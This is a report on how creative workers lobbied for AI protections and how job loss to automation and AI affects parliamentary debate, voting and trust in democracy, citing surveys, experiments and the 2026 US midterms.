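Some creators would rather have a small payment than a right to refuse that they can't enforce. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, surveyed its members in 2024, and 81% of respondents said they would want to join a collective licence for AI training where individual deals were impractical. Its members include journalists and translators whose individual works are worth too little to negotiate over.

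A collective licence lets a developer deal with one body instead of 100,000 writers. In late 2024, Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree for extended collective licences, which would also have covered people who had not joined a collecting society unless they opted out. Some collecting societies supported the decree, but many artists objected that it would license their work without asking them, and the ministry withdrew it within a few months.

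Each person's payment would probably be small. If developers paid £50 million a year into a fund and 250,000 people shared it equally, each would get £200 a year. That would be welcome to a writer whose old articles would otherwise earn nothing, but it would not replace the income from one lost client.

Lawsuits have led to larger payments than legislation. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the payment was for piracy, not training. The case did not include writers of web copy.

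### What 33 parliaments discuss

These campaigns could be just the ones that attracted news coverage. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026) provides a broader check, using 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Word lists in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read these and identified 5,317 that connected the technology to work, about one in 285 of all the speeches collected.

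The model recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for work and which responses they proposed. A speech could count towards two responses.

| Response | Examples | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, worker voice, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
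| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's labels against 538 speeches that a person had coded. Its labels for responses scored 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.83 on a set of deliberately difficult speeches coded by someone else. Errors of that size could shift the shares by a few percentage points but could not make compensation a major theme.

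Parties differed mostly over whether AI threatens workers. In speeches that took a clear view, the radical left called AI a threat about nine times in ten, while liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity 80% to 86% of the time. Social democrats were split about evenly. Speakers who saw a threat mostly proposed regulation, and even the radical left seldom proposed compensation.

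Chueri and Törnberg then grouped the speeches within each category by topic. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of the content of speeches about threats. In speeches about regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media (36.1%), followed by safeguards against displacement (27.2%). Rules on the software that manages workers came last (13.0%). Like the British organisations, members of parliament talked most about lost work when discussing threats and most about copyright when discussing regulation, though often in different speeches.

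The study counted 125 mentions of compensation, which implies about 430 mentions of copyright and creative work. Cultural jobs make up around 4% of employment in the EU, so creators get far more than a proportional share of attention in debates about regulating AI.

The topic figures are less reliable than the main categories. Software sorted short English summaries into groups, people named the groups, and nobody checked the result against hand-coded speeches. The creative topic also includes newspapers and broadcasters, which have their own disputes with AI companies. On the other hand, the study mostly covers lower houses, so it leaves out the House of Lords, where Kidron campaigned, and it excludes speeches about copyright that never mentioned work. Debate also doesn't always lead to law. The British Commons debated creators' rights at length and then voted down the disclosure rule.

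### Identity, property and jobs

The measures in force fit the idea that legislatures grant rights in a person's identity more readily than they protect jobs or income. Cruz told the Senate in September that his was the only major AI bill to become law in the current Congress. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has not passed a comparable law for people who lose work to AI.

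Legal protections for creators' property have done worse than protections for their identity, though. Creators already owned copyrights, and governments have spent these years discussing whether to weaken them. But a law's chances may depend more on how much it burdens AI companies than on whether it protects property or identity. A ban on unauthorised voice clones removes a small and embarrassing use of their products, and OpenAI endorsed it. A duty to get permission for training would apply to nearly everything they make, and the industry fought it. New York's labelling requirement gives no one a right in their identity, but it is cheap to comply with, and it passed.

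Most of the organisations asked legislators for laws on consent and copyright, and left limits on replacement to union contracts. The lack of laws against replacement therefore doesn't prove that legislators would have refused to pass them.

Some laws protect jobs. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals, insurers and others that receive its money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of texts critical to a patient's rights or care. The rule guarantees translators some work, although that work is post-editing, or correcting a machine's output. California and Illinois have passed laws requiring that people teach community college courses, and New York has restricted state agencies from using automated systems to displace their own employees.

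In each of these cases the government pays for at least part of the work, and mistakes could harm patients or students. Neither is true of an advertisement or a stock photograph. This suggests that court interpreters and medical translators are more likely than copywriters to win job protection, and that they would have a stronger case if they emphasized the risk to the public more than their own losses.

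Rules on notice have been weaker. Since March 2025, New York employers that report a mass layoff have had to state whether automation was a cause. In the first months, none said it was. A company may not know, or may prefer not to say. The form also doesn't cover freelancers.

Some governments also run income schemes for artists, but they created them for reasons other than AI. Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in 2022, as theatres and venues were recovering from the pandemic, and has since decided to continue the scheme. France has a special unemployment system for performers and technicians, who qualify by working 507 hours in a year. Dubbing actors who lose bookings to AI can draw on it, but only if they still work enough hours to qualify.

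### Who gained from being organised

Performers have more influence on legislation than their numbers would suggest. Customer service is a much larger occupation, but a 2025 Senate bill that would have required companies to tell callers when they were talking to AI, and let them ask for a person, has made far less progress than the NO FAKES Act.

Organisation is only part of the explanation. Performers also asked for a right that everyone could use. Coons promotes his bill, the NO FAKES Act, as protection for people "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington", and its supporters include a rape crisis network and the American Medical Association. Famous people also get meetings and headlines that translators do not. Large companies backed the performers too. Record labels pushed for the ELVIS Act, which lets them sue on behalf of artists under contract to them. The studios endorse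 the NO FAKES Act, though in 2026 they refused to promise writers any payment for scripts licensed for AI training.

Where those companies had different interests, creators gained less. The benefits also vary among creators. A well-known singer in Tennessee can now sue over a cloned voice and charge for a licensed one. An unknown narrator has the same right, but it does not protect her against synthetic voices that don't copy hers. Translators got one American health rule and copywriters got almost nothing, although some of the best evidence that AI took people's work comes from these two occupations.

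## How job loss to technology affects votes and policy views

Translators and copywriters who have lost clients to AI are too few to swing a national election. Their losses matter politically if many more voters lose work the same way, or if people who still have work start to fear losing it. Political scientists use the term "backlash" for a change in votes, protest or trust in institutions that follows from economic harm or the fear of it. Their best evidence comes from the much earlier replacement of factory workers by industrial robots.

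### Robots and the radical right

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They compared the growth in each area's exposure to robots between the 2012 and 2016 elections with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote. Trump improved more on Mitt Romney's 2012 result in areas where exposure had grown more. The link held after they accounted for offshoring, trade and the size of the manufacturing sector, and when they compared only places within the same state.

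A factory in a struggling town may install robots to survive while its workers turn against the governing party for other reasons. Frey and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, as Frey later did in his study of Google Translate. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its historical mix of industries and how quickly firms in other countries bought robots. Politics in Michigan can hardly have influenced what car makers abroad bought. But the method doesn't rule out that old car towns moved to the right for reasons unrelated to robots.

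The researchers also estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had been 10% lower, according to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). If exposure had barely grown before the election, she would also have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the Electoral College by 278 to 260. But Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so almost any influence on the vote could have decided them. The estimates also depend on nothing else changing, although some factories might have closed or moved abroad without robots.

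Evidence from Europe is similar. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People who were more vulnerable to automation supported the radical right more, even after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and other known influences.

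In an earlier paper, *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) estimated a person's exposure to robots partly from the jobs people in the region had done before the period they studied. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now work in a warehouse. More exposed people thought worse of the economy and their own well-being, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics, which may help explain how robots affect votes.

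People who lose income might be expected to vote for left-wing parties that promise higher benefits, so it is not obvious why these voters would turn to the right. One explanation is that populist parties directed their anger about lost jobs at trade, offshoring and immigration, as described in studies of earlier automation that Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) review in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. Another is that fewer workers belonged to unions, which used to connect them with the left. Stanig suspects that this is at least part of the answer, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. If he is right, the same shift could happen among copywriters and most translators, since few of them belong to a union.

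Colantone is more optimistic about automation than about import competition, which led to the decline of whole industrial districts. He told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, so in principle they produce money that governments could spend on redistribution and struggling regions.

### Three studies of AI and three different answers

AI mostly affects office work, so it may affect politics differently from robots. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) argues that workers in exposed jobs tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, which gives them less reason to want redistribution (taxes and benefits that move income from richer to poorer people). Lall tested this with survey and experimental data from Western Europe. People in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, of the left and of the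 populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. They were more supportive of the mainstream right.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds the opposite, that people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support radical-right parties. It uses three waves of the European Social Survey, covering 26 countries, and measures exposure by comparing the text of AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. The paper attributes the link mainly to people blaming migration for changes in the labour market and losing trust in politics. Because the survey asks about attitudes and party support at the same time, it can't easily show whether distrust leads people to support these parties or the parties' messages make people distrustful.

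The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The European Social Survey interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so they can't capture reactions to losing work to it. Patents probably also cover more industrial uses of AI, such as software that inspects products on an assembly line. Lall's data come from Western Europe, while the 26 countries include some outside it.

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared how US counties voted for president in 2020 and 2024. They measured AI's local effect by calculating how much of each county's job market tightness came from vacancies for AI jobs. A job market is tight when there are many vacancies for each unemployed person.

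A county where AI hiring took off may differ from other counties in many ways, so the researchers used a shift-share design, which combines a sudden nationwide change with each area's existing mix of jobs. The change here was the spread of AI after ChatGPT's release. The predicted effect can differ between two counties simply because one already had more of the occupations in which AI hiring grew.

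A typical difference between counties in AI hiring, about 0.1% in the share of vacancies for AI jobs, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds. The Democrats' national vote share fell in 2024, so counties with more AI hiring moved less towards Trump than they otherwise would have.

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. Moderate voters rewarded the president's party for a strong local economy, and AI jobs attracted graduates, who more often vote Democratic. If the first is right, the same hiring would help Republicans while a Republican is president. The second requires only that different people live in the county, not that anyone changed their mind.

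One extra AI vacancy in every thousand seems too small a change to move 3.4% of a county's voters. AI vacancies may be partly a sign that a place is prosperous and has many graduates, and such places were already moving away from Trump. The researchers adjusted for local economic conditions, robots, imports and Covid-19, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The larger problem for studying displacement is how the study measures AI adoption. A county's score rises when a bank advertises for ten machine-learning engineers, but not when a furniture shop stops paying a copywriter and uses ChatGPT. The study therefore provides evidence about the politics of AI hiring, but little about the politics of AI job losses.

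### What exposure hides

Exposure indices have a similar problem, because they can give the same score to workers whom AI helps and workers whom it replaces. This matters for politics. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of 1,000 workers in exposed jobs support the radical right. AI then makes most of them more productive, and support falls to 14% among these workers but rises to 24% among those who lose work.

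| Workers who lose work | Radical-right support among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14.5% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 16% |

Each worker reacts the same way in all three rows, but a researcher would find a fall in the first, no change in the second and a rise in the third. Lall and the European Social Survey paper could therefore both be right about their own samples.

Surveys that record people's current occupation make this worse. A translator who gave up and now works in a school office counts as an office worker, so the translators in the data are only those still translating. Anelli and colleagues avoided this error in their work on robots by using the jobs people did before the robots came.

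In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) tried to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. They used Anthropic's data on Claude, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for young workers, and gave twice as much weight to uses in which Claude completes the task alone as to uses in which a person works with it. Of the 100 most exposed US counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, when Democrats won fewer than a fifth of all counties. Two swing states, Arizona and Georgia, were among the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada, also a swing state, ranked last.

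Muro and colleagues stress that the link between a county's exposure to AI and its Democratic vote is only a correlation. Exposed counties are mostly cities with many office workers and graduates, who voted Democratic before chatbots existed. The researchers expect these counties to become centres of anxiety about AI, but their index doesn't measure whether anyone there has lost work.

Occupations with measured losses, such as translation and copywriting, would be a better test. But none of these studies reports how translators, writers, illustrators or voice actors voted after losing work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which covers workers' party loyalties and their use of AI, lists the link between AI use and voting as a subject for future research.

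Ordinary surveys include too few translators to show how losing work to AI affects their votes. Bloom and Makridis had 17,369 respondents from Gallup's panel of American workers, which is large for a poll. But only about one American worker in 2,200 is an interpreter or translator, so a sample of that size would contain about eight. County election results wouldn't help either, because freelancers live all over the country. Researchers would probably need to add questions about voting to a professional association's survey, and to include former members.

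These workers may react differently from factory workers. Borwein and colleagues point out that educated people in office jobs often hold more liberal cultural views than manual workers, so a campaign that blames immigrants may appeal to them less. A subtitler may also find it harder to blame foreigners when the agency has told them by email that a machine now does the first draft. But nobody has tested this on people who have lost such work.

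### Fear of job loss and trust in democracy

A backlash can also appear as lower trust in politics, with no change in votes. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the more common view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

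Tognetti (2026) reports in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* that the interviews took place in April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Very few respondents can therefore have lost work to generative AI, so the link between their views of AI and democracy mostly did not come from personal experience.

Someone who distrusts politicians may also expect the worst from new technology, so the survey alone can't show that fear of AI lowers trust. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They showed some participants a future in which AI replaces workers and others one in which it creates jobs. According to LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), those who saw AI replacing workers expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing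 to engage politically with AI.

The experiments compare bad news with good news, so part of the gap may come from the good news raising trust. They also measured people's reactions straight after the scenario, which may fade. People who hear such predictions every week could react more strongly or get used to them.

If fear of job loss makes people withdraw from politics, as the finding on engagement suggests, a backlash is less certain, because those with the most reason to want protection may be the least likely to demand it. Granulo thinks people's beliefs could change if they were told that AI's future is open and that democratic choices can shape it.

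### Worry about one's own job and worry about everyone's

Americans are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In March 2026, seven in ten thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in Gallup data from 2024 and 2025 analysed by Bloom and Makridis, only about one worker in eight thought it somewhat or very likely that technology or AI would eliminate their own job within five years.

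People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still feel that their own is safe. If AI eliminated one job in eight, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and seven in eight workers would also be right to feel safe. But some people may be too confident. Before 2022, a copywriter would have had little reason to tell a pollster that her job was in danger.

Other polls show the same difference less clearly. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than help it, while they were split on how it would affect their own lives. But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, found that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves. In Europe, the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions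 of AI and job security* reports that people in eight countries are sharply divided over how generative AI could affect their own job security, and that the divisions are similar in each country.

Worry about everyone's jobs may matter more politically than actual job losses, at least for now, because it is far more common and doesn't depend on anyone losing work. But it probably affects a person's vote less than losing a job would, since a voter can worry about AI and jobs in general while caring more about prices, health care or immigration.

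### Rules, compensation and the loss of work itself

People who fear AI tend to call for regulation before they call for financial support. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the core task they most often did at work. The video affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a translator's experience of seeing a machine do the job.

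Borwein and colleagues found something similar in a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Everyone watched a short video about ChatGPT, with examples of an employee using it to write a press release or answer a customer. They then said what they thought would happen to profits, prices, quality, wages, hiring and workers' skills when a firm adopts AI. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people by their whole pattern of answers.

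| Group | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills and benefits only firms |
| Complementers | 33.5% | It improves workers' skills and products, though hiring may fall |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference |

Respondents could then choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular. Substituters were more likely than complementers to choose regulating AI, taxing it and reducing immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining, but also trade restrictions, so the two groups don't divide simply into one that favors protection and one that favors adaptation.

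Respondents could pick only three policies, so someone who chose two kinds of regulation and lower immigration could not also choose unemployment benefits. The survey therefore measures priorities, and people who put regulation first may still favour compensation. The panel also consisted of people who had signed up to answer surveys. The substituters' beliefs may result from their politics as much as cause them.

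Battiston and colleagues found more support for compensation. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. All three versions slightly raised support for redistribution, for constraints on large technology companies and for spending on education. But their redistribution category included minimum wages and lower taxes on labour as well as a universal income. In most of this research, people demand rules more consistently than compensation, which has some support that depends on how researchers ask. Legislators seem to have the same priorities, since they seldom propose compensation in parliamentary debates.

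One reason may be that money doesn't replace everything people get from work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The paper, dated November 2026, sorts workers by their main reason for valuing their jobs:

- A third valued the work itself, for example because it gave them a sense of purpose.
- Just over a quarter (26%) worked mainly for pay and benefits.
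- Nearly a quarter (23%) valued the people and the sense of belonging.
- The remaining 17% valued recognition and prestige.

Jacobs then asked people what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to give up their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The median answer was 80% among those who valued the work itself and 70% among those who worked for the money. People who valued status would leave for 60%, apparently because many planned to look for status elsewhere. More than half of this group said they would start a business or seek another job.

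These motives were equally common across incomes and kinds of occupation, so illustrators and translators may not be unusual in minding the loss of the work as well as the fee. The answers are hypothetical, since few people have received such an offer, and giving up a job voluntarily differs from losing it to a machine. Jacobs works at both the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

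People who worked mainly for money supported redistribution most, took the most negative view of AI's effect on politics and were most eager to dismantle existing institutions. But in the other three groups, pessimism and the belief that the political system is rigged rose more steeply when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry. This may help explain why welfare benefits did not stop workers displaced by earlier technologies from drifting towards populists. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many people, but might not make up for the other things they lose.

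It is also a reason to take the demands of workers in the four occupations seriously. An illustrator who asks for control over her work may want the control itself, rather than a larger payment.

### What happens when politicians talk about AI

Borwein and colleagues found that views of AI already followed party lines in 2023, but differently in the United States and Canada. American substituters were more likely than complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020, while Canadian substituters were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with links to unions. Voters who see AI as a threat could therefore support the left or the right, depending on which party addresses their concerns.

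Since the survey, Trump's administration has allied itself with the large AI companies, although many Republican voters believe that AI replaces workers. Borwein and colleagues think Republican voters may adopt their leaders' views for a while. They also suggest that the party could return to blaming immigration for lost jobs, as populists did with earlier automation.

Battiston and colleagues tested how a politician's statement about AI and jobs affects demand for political intervention. In the group that read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement that promised to protect workers raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and a balanced one raised it by 4 points. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points.

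The effects on people's willingness to act were different. Respondents could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition to sign on Change.org. About 45% of those who had read no statement said they would sign one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced this by about three percentage points. The statements also reduced support for the extreme petitions. People who had been hopeful about technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists reacted more to the optimistic one, so the two sides moved closer together.

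Battiston and colleagues think this partly explains why parties had avoided AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters and motivate their own supporters to vote. But respondents in the experiment read only three paragraphs by an invented politician, while a real campaign would repeat its message for months through someone voters already like or dislike.

The petitions also show that stated support can lead to little action. Only about 3% of the sample, roughly 340 people, signed one. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The paper scales this up to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but participants were given a petition link at the end of a survey, and most Americans never will be.

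### American opinion and the 2026 midterms

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The poll covered 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The figure had hardly changed since February, when 63% said the same in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

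People who say AI is developing too fast may be thinking of deepfakes, electricity bills or AI escaping human control rather than jobs. When asked more directly, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers in its approach to AI, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said his main concern was that people would lose their jobs and that self-driving trucks would take his.

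Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers. They disagreed more about speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov had found a smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the wider gap, but the two pollsters use different panels and questions, so it isn't certain that the parties moved apart over the summer. If they did, Republican voters may have been following Trump, who has argued that slowing down would help China.

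There is less sign of a growing partisan divide over personal job risk. In Gallup's data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought they were likely to lose their jobs to technology or AI within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. The partisan gap in AI use at work did grow, from 3.6 points in the second quarter of 2024 to 5.3 points at the end of 2025. Over that period, the share using AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 13.2% to 27.8% among Democrats and from 9.6% to 22.5% among Republicans, whose use grew faster in proportion.

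The gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans has little to do with ideology. Democrats in the sample were nearly twice as likely to have a degree, and graduates use AI more. Bloom and Makridis found that the gap almost disappeared once they accounted for education. Among people with similar education, occupations and industries, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to use AI often.

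Before the midterm elections in November 2026, commentators expected AI to become a larger issue. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* called it an emerging wedge issue, one that could split a party's usual supporters. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* said a politician might use AI to dominate a party, as Trump had used trade. It also noted that Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia after linking high electricity bills to data centres.

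Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, including on job losses, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. But the publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that campaigned for AI safety did well. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the national result is weak evidence about AI's effect on votes either way.

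Voters may also have had no clear way to vote on AI jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who wants AI to slow down can't easily punish one party by voting for another that she trusts no more. A ballot measure on a local data centre gives her a direct choice, but there was no national vote on whether companies may replace their copywriters with AI.
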